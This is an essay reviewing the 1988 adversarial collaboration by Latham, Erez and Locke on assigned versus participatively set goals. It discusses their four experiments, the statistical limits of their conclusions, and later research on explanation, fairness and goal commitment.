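It made sense to start with this discussion, because two researchers who both report comparing assigned with participatively set goals may have used quite different procedures, and a journal article leaves out much of what an experimenter says to participants. Anyone repeating one side's experiment from the published description would have had to guess the rest. As SIOP points out, Latham and Erez had not considered several of their explanations before they talked, and probably could not have found them separately.

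Locke served as mediator. Erez accepted him even though he had written the 1980 review with Latham. Locke later said he rarely had to intervene, and never in a significant way.

Latham and Erez planned two experiments and agreed to run two more if necessary. They ran all four, and each took the lead on two. Research assistants conducted the sessions at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland.

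The two sides agreed on the exact words the experimenters would use and on how to measure the results. The wording needed care because it was a possible cause of their conflicting findings. If an experimenter had improvised a friendly remark while assigning a goal, it could have removed the difference they wanted to study. Because they agreed on the measures beforehand, neither side could complain afterwards that the other had asked the wrong questions about commitment.

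The experimenters did not know the hypotheses. An experimenter who believes that people resent assigned goals may read out the assignment in a flat voice but lead a discussion more brightly, and the participants may respond as she expected. Keeping the prediction from her removes one reason for her tone to vary in a way that favors the theory, though it may still vary for other reasons.

### Five explanations, and three more

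The meeting produced five explanations for the conflicting results.

Latham suspected that Erez's tasks had not seemed important. His own participants had done real jobs or brainstormed on questions he presented as mattering to someone, while some of hers had drawn up simulated schedules or evaluated job descriptions. People who find a task worthwhile have a reason to commit to whatever goal they receive, but a say in the goal may be the only thing that interests them in a task that seems pointless. On this view, participation had helped in Erez's experiments because it made up for a dull task.

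The two had also meant different things by participation. In Latham's experiments, one person agreed on a goal with a supervisor or experimenter, while in Erez's, five or six people discussed the goal as a group. Earlier research had found that goals set by groups led to higher commitment and better performance than goals people set alone, so Erez could argue that Latham had left out the part of participation that makes it effective. Farrelly goes further and says that Latham was really studying relations between bosses and employees. That seems too harsh, because many employees get a say in their goals by talking with their boss, but a subordinate talking to a superior is in a weaker position than someone talking to equals.

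The third explanation was the instructions that came with an assigned goal. Latham's were polite and friendly, and Erez's were not.

Another difference was that half the participants in Erez's work had set their own goals before anyone assigned or discussed one. Erez and her colleagues had found higher commitment among those who hadn't. Latham and Erez guessed that the people who had set goals were annoyed at being misled, particularly when the new goal was very high. If a manager asks the packer how many she can pack, hears "45", and then tells her to pack 55, she may wonder why the manager asked, and she also has her own goal to fall back on.

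The fifth explanation was culture. Erez had run her experiments in Israel, which was more collectivist than the United States and Canada, where Latham had worked. People who expect groups to make decisions might react badly to an imposed goal. Erez's comparison of Israeli and American students had already suggested this.

As the work went on, the researchers found three more differences, all of them in Erez's procedures:

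- She had used two phases of work in order to vary the difficulty of the goal.
- She had given instructions meant to raise self-efficacy, but only to people who took part in setting their goals.
- She had told people to reject goals they did not agree with.

The instructions about self-efficacy are the most awkward of the three for Erez, because they mean that her two groups differed in more than participation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bare assigned goal produces an average commitment of 4, a few words of encouragement raise it to 5.5, and participation adds nothing once people have been encouraged. Latham encourages everyone, gets 5.5 in both groups, and concludes that participation makes no difference. Erez encourages only the people who participate, gets 4 in the assigned group and 5.5 in the participative group, and concludes that participation raises commitment by 1.5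 points. Two careful researchers could disagree for years in this way without either making an error in recording or analysing the results.

Permission to reject a goal could also have made commitment vary more in Erez's experiments. People who are told they may refuse have less reason to be polite, so they may report doubts on the questionnaire that they would otherwise hide. Erez was right to suspect that Latham's way of introducing goals had raised commitment, but her own procedures may likewise have lowered it.

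### What the experimenters had been saying

SIOP reprints the two researchers' usual instructions for assigning a goal. Latham's experimenter first thanked people for agreeing to take part, then said that Weyerhaeuser, the timber company, had hired the researchers to do a particular piece of work and that the participants were now familiar with the task. The experimenter then gave the goal, starting with "I would like you to", and ended by describing it as "difficult but attainable".

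Erez's experimenter told people that they had practiced to get familiar with the task and were now being asked to attain a certain score in a certain number of minutes.

Both versions include the goal and a reminder that people know the task. Erez's also gives the time limit. Latham's adds thanks, a personal request, a company that wants the work done, and an assurance that the goal is within reach. A manager using Erez's version would tell the packer roughly, "You've had your trial run. Now do 50 an hour until noon." A manager using Latham's would thank her for coming in, mention the customer who needs the orders, and say that 50 is hard but she can do it.

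Latham, Erez and Locke called these two approaches "tell" and "tell and sell". Latham's instructions sell the goal only modestly, without a long argument for it or an explanation of how the experimenter arrived at the number. But the company's name gives people a reason to think the work matters, and the last sentence gives them a reason to think they can succeed. Locke and colleagues' 1980 review had treated acceptance of a goal as depending on just these two judgments. The thanks and the polite request might also help on their own, and comparing the two scripts cannot show which element had the effect.

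It also changes what Latham's earlier results mean. He had reported that people accept assigned goals as readily as goals they help to set, but he had shown this only when a courteous person told them that the work had a purpose and the goal was attainable. Many managers speak like this, so the finding was still useful, but it did not cover a manager who sends the packer only a number.

### Two experiments on brainstorming and importance

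In the first experiment, 94 MBA students did a brainstorming task of the kind Latham had often used. Average commitment was between 5.17 and 5.44 in every condition, so the students were about equally committed whatever the experimenters did.

This was the pattern Erez had objected to in Latham's earlier work, though Latham could take it as more evidence for his own view.

However, the experimenters had made an error in setting the goals, so the experiment was a poor test of either view. Latham, Erez and Locke reported the mistake in their article, a disclosure that SIOP singles out as unusual. They could easily have dropped the experiment or described it as a pilot study. But because the two sides had agreed on the plan together, each would have noticed an omission that favored the other.

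In the second experiment, with 64 undergraduates, the researchers made the goals harder. Students with an assigned goal on a task presented as unimportant had an average commitment of 4.00, while the averages in the other conditions ranged from 5.44 to 5.81. The 1.44-point gap between the two lowest averages was more than five times the whole range in the first experiment.

Commitment fell only when students were assigned a hard goal on an unimportant task. They stayed committed if they had a say in the goal or if the task seemed important. This fits Latham's suggestion that participation makes up for a task people don't care about. It also supports Erez, because it shows that people, including North American students, sometimes commit less to an assigned goal than to one they helped set.

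The harder goals are a likely reason the difference appeared in the second experiment and not in the first. But the researchers had also switched from MBA students to undergraduates, so comparing the two experiments cannot completely separate the effect of the goals from the effect of the participants.

Performance did not differ reliably between the conditions. The least committed students did not produce reliably less than the rest, so the experiment showed the first step in Erez's model but not the second, from commitment to performance. Hannan's credit-application experiment had the same result in 1975. In so short a session, compliance alone may have been enough to keep people working.

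### Tell, tell and sell, and participation

The third experiment was the decisive one. It was also the largest, with 135 undergraduates, and its task was much closer to Erez's work than to Latham's. The students made class schedules, and the experimenters counted how many they completed.

The students received their goals in one of three ways. Some were told the goal briefly with no explanation, following Erez's practice (the "tell" assignment). Others got a "tell-and-sell" assignment modeled on Latham's approach, which was usually to say that someone needed the work and that the goal was difficult but within reach. The rest helped set the goal.

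Each earlier experiment had lacked one of these conditions. Latham had compared "tell and sell" with participation and found little difference, while Erez had compared "tell" with participation and found a large one. Their results seemed to contradict each other because both had treated "assigned" as a single condition. The researchers could now test all three methods in one experiment, with the same task and measures, and see whether both results would appear.

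Students in the tell-and-sell group and students who participated were both more committed than students in the tell group. A manager who had assigned goals without explanation could therefore have improved commitment either by setting the goals with employees or by adding a few sentences to explain them.

Performance differed only among students with low ability at the task:

| How low-ability students received their goal | Average number of schedules completed |
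|---|---|
| Tell | 10.25 |
| Tell and sell | 12.78 |
| Participation | 14.35 |

Low-ability students in the tell-and-sell group completed about 25 percent more schedules than those in the tell group, and those who participated completed 40 percent more. These are large differences for a small change in procedure. If the gains carried over to packing, explaining the goal to a slow packer would raise her output from 32 orders an hour to 40, and discussing it with her would raise it to about 45.

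The participation group also averaged 1.57 more schedules than the tell-and-sell group, or about 12 percent more. Latham, Erez and Locke did not treat this difference as reliable and concluded that the two methods were equally effective. The difference nonetheless favored participation, as did the pooled results of Latham's own earlier studies.

Only the less able students may have been affected because commitment should matter most when a goal is hard. A target number of schedules that a quick student would reach comfortably may daunt a slow one. A slow student who is given only the number, with no sign that it is attainable, has good reason to give up, while a quick student can see after a few minutes that she is on course. This explanation is reasonable, but it was easy to think of once the results were known, and the comparison leaves out the abler students, so the finding is weaker evidence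 than a difference across all 135 students would have been.

### The fourth experiment

The last experiment was much smaller, with 28 undergraduates. It returned to features of Erez's earlier procedure that had come to light after the first meeting. The students worked in two phases, and the experimenters invited them to reject goals they did not agree with.

Very few managers would invite a worker to refuse a target. The packer knows her manager expects her to accept it or at least keep quiet, so Latham could regard the procedure as artificial. But the procedure is useful for finding out why the earlier experiments disagreed. If people commit less once they have permission to refuse, Erez's participants would have looked less committed than Latham's even with identical goals.

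According to SIOP's account of the four experiments, the instructions to reject disliked goals and the instructions meant to raise self-efficacy both affected commitment but not performance. The two-phase design had little or no effect on commitment or performance.

The experiment compared a bare assignment with participation when people felt free to refuse. It had no tell-and-sell condition, so it could not show whether a good explanation would work as well as a discussion in that situation. This is a pity, because permission to refuse makes the test harder. People who feel obliged to accept a goal may respond to a courteous explanation much as they would to a discussion, while people who can say no may want more than an assurance that the goal is attainable. Only the scheduling experiment compared all three methods.

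### Which differences mattered

Latham, Erez and Locke identified the difference in instructions as the major reason Latham's and Erez's results conflicted. Erez had given people with assigned goals very brief "tell" instructions, while Latham had used "tell and sell" instructions.

They found that four other differences had a more moderate effect: the difficulty of the goal, setting personal goals before the experiment proper, the instructions meant to raise self-efficacy, and the instructions to reject disliked goals. According to SIOP, these changed commitment but not performance. The remaining differences (task importance, group discussion, cultural values and the two-phase design) had little or no effect.

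The moderate causes all help to explain why Erez saw a gap where Latham did not. Hard goals give people a reason to resist, people who have already chosen a lower goal have an alternative, and people who are told they may reject a goal can admit that they dislike it. Encouraging only the participating group then widens the gap by helping that group. None of these features would have looked like a flaw on its own to a reader of Erez's articles, and some were reasonable choices for studying what happens when people don't accept their goals. Latham's procedures tended to narrow the gap. His goals were often moderate enough for people to beat on average, his experimenters were pleasant, and nobody suggested that people could refuse.

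Task importance was one of the minor causes. Commitment to assigned goals dropped sharply on the unimportant task in the second experiment, but the drop appeared in only one condition, and in no other experiment, and did not reliably affect performance. It also occurred only when the goal was hard, which is one reason to give goal difficulty the larger role.

The small effect of group discussion is more surprising. It counts against a long line of thought, from Lewin's studies of housewives to Erez's own work with Arad, in which discussion with peers was a large part of what made participation work. The result is fairly good news for a manager, since meeting with the whole team takes more time than speaking briefly with each packer.

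The experiments were least able to rule out culture as an explanation. Both universities were American, so the researchers could not compare how Israelis and Americans responded to the same instructions. American students also responded badly to a curtly assigned goal, which showed that a cultural difference was not necessary for that response. Culture could still make the same curt instruction more damaging in a kibbutz than in Seattle.

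According to Farrelly, Locke was most struck by how many differences in procedure can arise between two people supposedly studying the same phenomenon. Erez attributed this to researchers being part of their own setting, with nothing outside it to compare it with. An experimenter who always thanks participants does not think of the thanks as a treatment until someone who never thanks them points out that it might be one.

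### An early adversarial collaboration

Psychologists now call this method adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together on a test that both sides accept beforehand. Latham, Erez and Locke described their method as unique and urged others to use it. According to SIOP, theirs was apparently the first published example in psychology. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) searched for such projects and listed 17 in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. The 1988 study was the earliest by ten years.

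The Academy of Management honored the article as the outstanding publication in organizational behavior in 1988, Farrelly reports, and a 1992 book, *Doing Exemplary Research*, reprinted it with comments from other researchers. It seems to have gone largely unnoticed elsewhere in psychology. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented adversarial collaboration as a new method, and Locke wrote to tell them it wasn't. Four months after their article appeared, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Erratum*, conceded that the method, "though good, is not new", and apologized to Latham, Erez and Locke. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the method, confirms in a lecture that he devised his version without knowing of theirs (Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*).

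The 2001 collaboration concerned an error in reasoning about probability. People read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and many judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fit each description and worded the question clearly. Kahneman expected it to persist with one of Hertwig's proposed wordings, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

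In the first experiment, each person judged one of the descriptions along with a single unrelated occupation. People estimated on average that 25 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, while others who saw Hertwig's wording estimated that 40 were feminist bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed removing the unrelated occupation, and the two averages were almost the same, at 21 and 22. For the third experiment, Kahneman proposed including five unrelated items and asking people to rank everything first. People made the error again, with averages of 14 and 23. Each man had found conditions under which his prediction held, but they still interpreted the results differently.

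This closely resembles the dispute over goals. In both cases the answer depended on a procedural detail that neither theory addressed in much detail. The outcome in 1988 was tidier, partly because Latham and Erez had obtained their conflicting results with different instructions and could test those instructions directly. They also ended up agreeing on the main practical point, that an assigned goal with an explanation works as well as one set jointly.

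In the protocol Mellers and colleagues propose, the two sides agree on a first study and say in advance which results would change their minds, at least somewhat. They accept that this study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose another. The 1988 plan was similar, with two experiments at first and two in reserve. Other rules seem designed for people who trust each other less. The arbiter keeps a record of the predictions, controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Kahneman recalls that he and Hertwig both badly wanted to win, and that the work was sometimes unpleasant.

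Kahneman doubts that such projects change many minds. Years earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. They designed experiments that both accepted beforehand as fair tests, but whenever a result went against one of them, that person quickly thought of a way to reconcile it with their theory. He thinks people find it hard to reason from their theory to a result they don't expect, but much easier to adjust the theory once they know the result. He still recommends the method, because researchers tend to choose experiments that favor their own views without realizing it, and an opponent will push for the ones that don't.

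Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and the rest found the question complicated. None said the results had supported the other side more than their own. Most thought the work was better than their other research. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. Researchers who had abandoned a collaboration did not respond, so these figures probably overstate how well such collaborations usually go.

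Latham, Erez and Locke each added a separate comment at the end of their article, and some of their disagreements were still there.

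## How far the four experiments settle the dispute

Latham, Erez and Locke's scheduling experiment is good evidence that people commit less to a goal when it is assigned curtly. It reproduced both of the earlier, conflicting results side by side, and it is hard to think of a more direct way to show why the two bodies of research disagree.

Their conclusion that an explanation works as well as participation is much less secure. Only the scheduling experiment compared the two. It found no significant difference, but an experiment of this size can easily miss a real one.

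### Equally effective, or not shown to differ

Two later readers took different lessons from the same comparison. According to SIOP, tell and sell matched participation on both commitment and performance. Farrelly writes that participation did no better than a supportively stated goal on performance but did raise commitment. Latham, Erez and Locke reported no such advantage, so Farrelly misdescribes their conclusion. Their figures are less clear. They printed these averages for commitment:

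| | Tell and sell (54 students) | Participation (47 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Had first set a goal of their own | 4.81 | 5.49 |
| Had not | 5.74 | 5.72 |
| Whole group | 5.27 | 5.30 |

The bottom row shows practically no difference, but its participation figure of 5.30 can't be the average of 5.49 and 5.72, because it is lower than both. With 24 students in the first cell and 23 in the second, the average should be 5.60. The tell-and-sell figures are consistent. Latham, Erez and Locke may have adjusted the overall figure for another factor, such as ability. Otherwise, at least one of the three participation figures is wrong.

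A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point, the interval for participation's advantage runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 points using the printed average, and from about −0.1 to 0.7 points using the recalculated one.

To claim that two methods are equally effective, a researcher should state what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is half a point, about a third of the drop in commitment that the second experiment found for assigned goals on an unimportant task. The interval around the printed average lies within this limit, but the interval around the recalculated average includes an advantage of 0.7. So the main practical conclusion of the four experiments may depend on which figure is the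 misprint.

A test with a stricter limit would fail either way. If two methods are equal, an experiment needs about 70 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they differ by less than half a standard deviation. It needs about 430 in each group to have the same chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

None of this shows that participation is better. Both intervals include zero, and the printed average, if correct, rules out a large advantage for participation among students like these. That would be useful to a manager, who could reasonably skip the discussion if it could add at most a few tenths of a point. But it would not show that assigned and participatively set goals work equally well.

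### People who already had a goal of their own

The same table contains a hint in Erez's favor. Participation led tell and sell by 0.68 points among students who had first set their own goal, while the two methods were level among the others.

This comparison is a calculation made after the fact from the published averages. Latham, Erez and Locke found no reliable sign that the effect of the method depended on whether students had set a goal beforehand (the overall interaction was not significant). If the standard deviation was again about one point and the tell-and-sell students were split evenly, the advantage of 0.68 has an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2. That interval excludes zero, but anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find a subgroup with a gap. The proper test is whether the gap was larger in one subgroup than in the other, and the interval for that difference runs from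 about −0.1 to 1.5, which includes zero.

The possible misprint affects this result too. If 5.30 and 5.72 are both right, the 5.49 should be about 4.90, and the advantage among students with their own goals shrinks to less than a tenth of a point.

If the pattern held up, though, it would matter a good deal, because people at work usually have a number in mind before a target is set. The packer knows she does 40 orders an hour and may have decided that averaging 45 would make a decent month. A manager who explains why 50 is important and attainable still has to persuade her to give up 45. In a discussion, she can propose 45 and hear what is wrong with it, or convince the manager that 50 is the wrong target. The pattern would mean that an explanation is enough for newcomers and students, who have no goal yet, but that experienced workers need a say, so Erez would be right about most of the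 cases managers care about.

Latham and Erez had already suspected that people resent being asked for a goal and then overruled. If that resentment produced the low 4.81, the result shows only that a manager shouldn't ask for a number and then ignore the answer. A better experiment would have people write down a private goal that the experimenter never sees, so that they would still have a number of their own but no reason to feel misled.

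### How much the performance results can bear

The evidence for equal performance is also weak. Among the less able students, those who participated finished 12 percent ahead of those who got an explanation, a gap most managers would probably consider meaningful. If half the students in each group counted as less able, the comparison had roughly 25 students on each side. With samples that small, the chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation is about 40 percent, so failing to detect one is not strong evidence that the groups performed equally.

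The second experiment was weaker still. Its 64 students were spread over several conditions, with groups as small as 9 and 10. A comparison of two groups that size has about an 18 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and less than a 40 percent chance of detecting a large difference of 0.8. The true difference would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the chance to reach 80 percent. Comparing one half of the students with the other half would raise the chance of detecting half a standard deviation to only about 50 percent.

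The experiment is weak evidence against the second step in Erez's model, from commitment to performance. Commitment dropped by 1.44 points without a reliable drop in performance, but the groups were small. If each point of commitment raises performance by 0.3 standard deviations, the drop should lower performance by about 0.43 standard deviations. Groups of 9 and 10 would show a significant difference only about one time in seven, so this result was likely even if Erez were right.

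The results for goal difficulty are another sign that the experiments were poor at detecting effects on performance. SIOP lists difficulty among the factors that changed commitment but not performance, yet the wider research leaves little doubt that harder goals raise performance. If the four experiments could not detect that effect, we should not expect them to detect the smaller benefit of participation. Alternatively, the harder goals may have lowered commitment enough to cancel out the benefit of higher aims. Either way, finding "no reliable effect on performance" does not show that there was no effect.

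The sample sizes also weaken the ranking of causes. The researchers judged task importance a minor factor, but they tested it in one experiment with a mistake in its goals and another with very small groups. They judged the wording of the instructions a major factor. The wording may well have mattered most, but its effect was also the most likely to be detected because they tested it in the largest experiment.

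### The goal that participating students refused

The fourth experiment has a different problem. The experimenters invited people to reject goals they disliked, and the groups that helped set their goals refused the harder one, so they were no longer aiming at the same level as the students with assigned goals.

The participating students had easier goals, which removes the usual safeguard of keeping goals equally hard across groups. An easier goal is easier to commit to, so a higher commitment score in the participating groups might reflect the lower target rather than having a say. For performance, the bias probably runs the other way. Lower goals usually produce less work, so the participating students might have performed worse than they would have with the harder goal, and this could hide a real benefit of participation.

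Twenty-eight students are too few to correct for the difference statistically. Members of a group who turn down a goal together also aren't independent cases, since one persuasive student may have changed the others' minds.

Some of Latham's loggers and engineers had set harder goals when they took part in setting them, but these students bargained the goal down. The loggers and engineers were doing their own jobs, whereas the students were doing a task for an experimenter who had just told them they could say no. A manager who invites the packers to discuss a target of 55 should probably be ready for it to rise or fall. If they settle on 48, the manager may have lost some output, or may have learned that the packers were never going to reach 55.

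### What Latham, Erez and Locke still disputed

In their closing comments, all three were pleased with the work. SIOP quotes Latham calling it "as exciting as it was illuminating", and Erez thought the method of resolving the dispute was as important as the result, because other researchers could copy it. They still disagreed about what some of the findings meant.

One disagreement between Latham and Erez was whether higher commitment matters if performance stays the same. Latham, who had spent years trying to get more timber out of logging crews, found it hard to recommend a method that takes longer and produces no more. Erez had reason to value commitment even without an immediate gain in performance, because a session lasts less than an hour, while a packer works toward a monthly target for many hours unsupervised. Commitment that makes no difference during a session might make one by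 the third week. This is plausible, but none of the four experiments lasted long enough to test it. The argument may also be premature, because the experiments were too small to show that commitment rose without any gain in performance.

They also disagreed about whose laboratory conditions were more artificial. Latham objected to inviting participants to reject goals, since employers don't do this. Erez could answer that it is just as artificial to study students who do whatever an experimenter asks. Farrelly notes that the participants received course credit. They had little to lose by agreeing to a high number of schedules, and no reason to argue. If people go along with any goal for half an hour, every method of setting goals will look about equally good. This compliance objection applies to nearly all the laboratory research on assigned goals.

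The objection also applies to the questionnaires. When an experimenter thanks people and makes a polite request, it becomes slightly rude for them to answer that they don't care about the goal. Some of the commitment that tell and sell produced may therefore have been politeness. Politeness probably doesn't explain all of it, because the less able students also got more done after an explanation, though people can also work harder to be polite.

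Erez seems to have the better argument on this point. Even without an invitation to refuse, the packer can slow down when the supervisor leaves, as the woods workers apparently did, hold her output to an agreed level, like the pressers at the pajama factory, or look for another job. A student in a short session has few of these options. Permission to reject the goal is a crude substitute for them, but without it the student has less freedom than most employees. Latham's point still holds for ordinary targets that few workers would want to refuse.

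The last dispute was about culture. All the participants were students at American universities, so Erez still had reason to think that the joint conclusion might not hold in other cultures. The experiments did not test whether an explanation works as well as participation where people expect to make decisions together.

Adversarial collaborations commonly end with some disagreement. Isch and colleagues knew of none in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat, and five of the researchers they heard from complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. One arbiter thought both sides had usually been exaggerating beforehand, which fits the dispute over goals fairly well. Another participant said nobody had changed their mind because the results were not significant in either direction.

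In 1988 a nonsignificant result helped bring the two sides together. It was also the result both could most easily accept, since Latham could say that assigned goals work and Erez could say that they fail when a manager assigns them badly. Their agreement is good evidence that neither side had rigged the test, but not much evidence that the two methods are equal, because designing an experiment jointly does not make its groups larger.

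### Critics and a later test

Farrelly complains that the researchers did not control for personality, gender, age, stress or morale. This matters little for the scheduling experiment, since random assignment tends to even out such traits when each group has about 50 people. It is a more serious problem with groups of 9 and 10, because three or four unusually keen students could easily end up in the same group. Farrelly's doubts about the short tasks and the business students are more important, because random assignment cannot show how a warehouse crew would respond over several months.

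According to Farrelly, John Campbell praised the work's clear definitions in 1992 and contrasted them with the Hawthorne studies, well-known factory experiments whose results people still dispute because it is unclear what the researchers changed. The praise is fair for the comparison between the three methods, although "tell and sell" itself combines several ingredients.

Li and Butler (2004), in *The Effects Of Participation In Goal Setting And Goal Rationales*, tested part of the 1988 conclusion in another laboratory study, which examined whether the effects of participation and explanation depend on each other. Giving reasons for a goal raised commitment more when the goal was assigned than when people had helped set it. This independently supports the idea that a goal assigned without explanation or discussion lacks something that either one can supply.

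Li and Butler's finding that reasons matter more for assigned goals does not show that explanation accounts for all of participation's effect on commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving reasons raises commitment from 4.5 to 5.3 for an assigned goal, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 for a goal people helped set. That would match the finding, yet the people who helped set their goals would still be ahead by 0.4 points.

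## What an explanation adds to an assigned goal

"Tell and sell" combines several things a manager might do, and the 1988 experiments did not separate them. Suppose the manager wants the packer to do 50 orders an hour. The manager can explain the goal's purpose, for example by telling her that a hospital is waiting for the orders. The manager can also argue that the goal is attainable, perhaps by pointing out that she packed 48 an hour last Tuesday. The manager can give either reason in a friendly or unfriendly tone. Finally, the manager can treat her fairly, which includes being honest about where the number came from and answering her questions.

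The first two are easy to confuse. In their 2002 summary of goal-setting research, Locke and Latham wrote that an assigned goal works as well as a participatively set one if the manager gives its "purpose or rationale". But in the scheduling experiment, the explanation was an argument that students could reach the goal. A manager who follows the 2002 wording might tell the packer about the hospital but leave her convinced that 50 is impossible, and the scheduling experiment doesn't show that explaining only the purpose would work.

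### Purpose

The best evidence about the role of purpose comes from the second joint experiment, in which commitment to a hard assigned goal dropped only when the experimenters presented the task as unimportant. Having a reason to care about the task seems to have made up for having no say in setting the goal.

However, the groups were tiny, so if individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point, the true gain in commitment from making the task seem important could be from half a point to nearly two and a half. The flawed first experiment found no such gain.

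These experiments also varied the importance of the task, which is different from a reason for the goal. The hospital gives the packer a reason to pack, but not to pack 50 an hour instead of 45. A reason for the number might be that the truck leaves after an eight-hour shift and has to carry 400 orders. At 45 an hour, 40 of them would wait until the next day. This kind of reason seems more likely to persuade someone who already cares about her work and has settled on a lower target, but the joint experiments did not test it.

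Education researchers have studied the similar problem of how to motivate students during lessons that are useful but dull. Jang (2008) cites substantial research suggesting that students who value a learning activity, for instance because it serves their future goals, are more likely to engage with it, persist and do well. Purpose therefore plausibly matters, but students may value an activity for many reasons, so we cannot infer from this link how much a teacher can achieve by explaining the activity's value.

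### Attainability

In the scheduling experiment, students who heard an argument that the goal was attainable were more committed to it than students who were given only the number. This is the strongest evidence that such an argument helps. The instructions meant to raise self-efficacy also affected commitment.

Evidence that a goal is out of reach may have the opposite effect. In Erez and Zidon's experiment, as Gescheidle describes it, engineers and technicians saw a made-up chart comparing the groups' scores with those of supposedly expert researchers, and they overwhelmingly rejected the goals. The goals really were very hard, so we can't tell how much the chart contributed. Still, if people respond to evidence that they will fail, they probably also respond to evidence that they can succeed.

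An assurance probably works better when it refers to something the person has done. Gescheidle notes that self-efficacy seems to rest more on past performance than on future potential, so "You did 48 last Tuesday" should persuade the packer more than "I know you can do it", especially if the manager says the latter to everyone. "I know you can do it" would also be hard to say truthfully to a packer who has never done more than 35, and the honest course then is to lower the target or teach her a faster method.

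### Tone

Latham's usual script was also more polite than Erez's, so a simple preference for a pleasant boss could have explained much of the conflict between their earlier results.

The scheduling experiment counts against this. Students rated the experimenter's supportiveness at an average of 4.03 in the tell-and-sell group and 4.62 in the tell group. If tone had produced the higher commitment, the tell-and-sell experimenter should have seemed more supportive, but students rated that experimenter slightly lower.

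Students who heard an explanation did not find the experimenter kinder, which also makes it less likely that they reported high commitment out of politeness. They would have had more reason to be polite if they had found the experimenter kinder.

Based on the ratings, normal differences in an experimenter's warmth are unlikely to explain the benefit of tell and sell. Neither group met a hostile experimenter, so the ratings provide little evidence about the effects of a rude or contemptuous manager.

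### Fair treatment

Psychologists who study fairness at work distinguish procedural justice from interactional justice. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision is made, including whether the packer had a chance to argue for 45. Interactional justice is the perceived fairness of how the person who makes or announces the decision treats her. Participation should mainly improve procedural justice, and explanation should mainly improve interactional justice.

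In the laboratory study that found reasons mattered more for assigned goals, Li and Butler also tested whether perceived fairness was a mediator, a step through which reasons or participation affect commitment. Their results supported interactional justice as a mediator between receiving reasons and commitment, but did not support procedural justice as one between participation and commitment.

On this account, the packer becomes more committed to the target of 50 partly because the manager thought she was owed a reason, whether or not the reason itself persuades her. She might think the truck schedule is a poor reason for such a high target and still appreciate that the manager explained it.

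The evidence that reasons raise commitment by making treatment seem fair is weaker than the evidence that they raise commitment at all. Experimenters can decide who hears a reason, but not who regards the treatment as fair. A good reason may make people more confident about a goal, and that confidence may lead them to judge the person who set it more kindly. Perceived fairness would then accompany commitment without causing it. An experiment could separate fairness from confidence by giving some people a courteous and honest explanation with no encouraging news, such as "head office chose this number and I don't know why".

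Participation may affect satisfaction differently. Roberson and colleagues, including Locke, had 235 undergraduates complete three rounds of a class-scheduling task of the kind used in the 1988 experiment. Their goals were assigned, self-set or participatively set. Students who felt they had participated more saw the decision procedure as fairer, and those who saw it as fairer tended to be more satisfied. The researchers suggested that perceived fairness might help explain why earlier studies of participation had disagreed.

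The two studies are compatible, because a person can be satisfied without being committed to the goal. The packer may leave a meeting pleased that the manager listened to her and still have no intention of packing 50 orders an hour. Li and Butler may also have missed a real effect of procedural justice.

Accounting researchers have applied the same reasoning to budgets, which are goals that managers often have a strong interest in disputing. *The Influence of Fairness Perceptions and Goal Commitment on Managers' Performance* (2002) starts from earlier findings that managers who see budgeting as fair perform better, and proposes that they do so because they are more committed to the budget's goals. The study examined participation's effect on commitment only through fairness, so it can't show how much of the effect is direct.

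Van Lill, Roodt and de Bruin (2020) examined fairness in more detail in *The relationship between managers' goal-setting styles and subordinates' goal commitment*, a survey of 451 working adults in South Africa. They broadened two factors from the 1988 study, participation and reasons for the goal, into employees' impressions of a manager's warmth and intellectual competence. Combining the two impressions gave four styles of goal setting.

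| Style | How employees see the manager | Correlation with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | Discusses goals thoughtfully and invites other views | 0.82 |
| Directive | Assigns goals with clarity and conviction | 0.71 |
| Complaisant | Gives up the organization's goals to suit employees | 0.14 |
| Hostile | Undermines discussion and misrepresents facts | −0.66 |

A manager who assigned goals clearly did almost as well as one who discussed them, while one who merely gave way to employees gained very little. Van Lill and colleagues also divided interactional justice into informational justice, which concerns whether the manager is honest and explains things properly, and interpersonal justice, which concerns whether the manager is polite and respectful. Only informational justice mediated the relationship between a manager's style and employees' commitment. This agrees with the scheduling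 experiment, where the explanation raised commitment although the experimenter seemed no more supportive. The deliberative style was also directly related to commitment, more strongly than any other style, so discussion may add something that honest information does not.

These correlations are high enough to be suspect. Informational justice and commitment correlated at 0.89, but the same people rated both on the same occasion. The commitment questions included how satisfied employees were with the goals their manager set, so the answers partly reflect opinions of the manager. Someone who likes the boss will tend to rate everything highly. The two kinds of justice correlated at 0.78, and when two measures overlap this much, a modest difference in how well each predicts commitment can make one look like the whole explanation.

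Two cases from industry suggest that honesty also matters because workers have to believe what they hear. Gescheidle recounts a study by Earley of tire workers in the United States and England. Representatives of each plant explained the new production goals and why the change was necessary. The American workers met the goals, but output at the English plant stayed well below target until a union representative explained the goals, after which it rose and eventually reached the target. The obvious explanation is that the English workers trusted the union more than the company, though the extra time and second explanation may also have helped.

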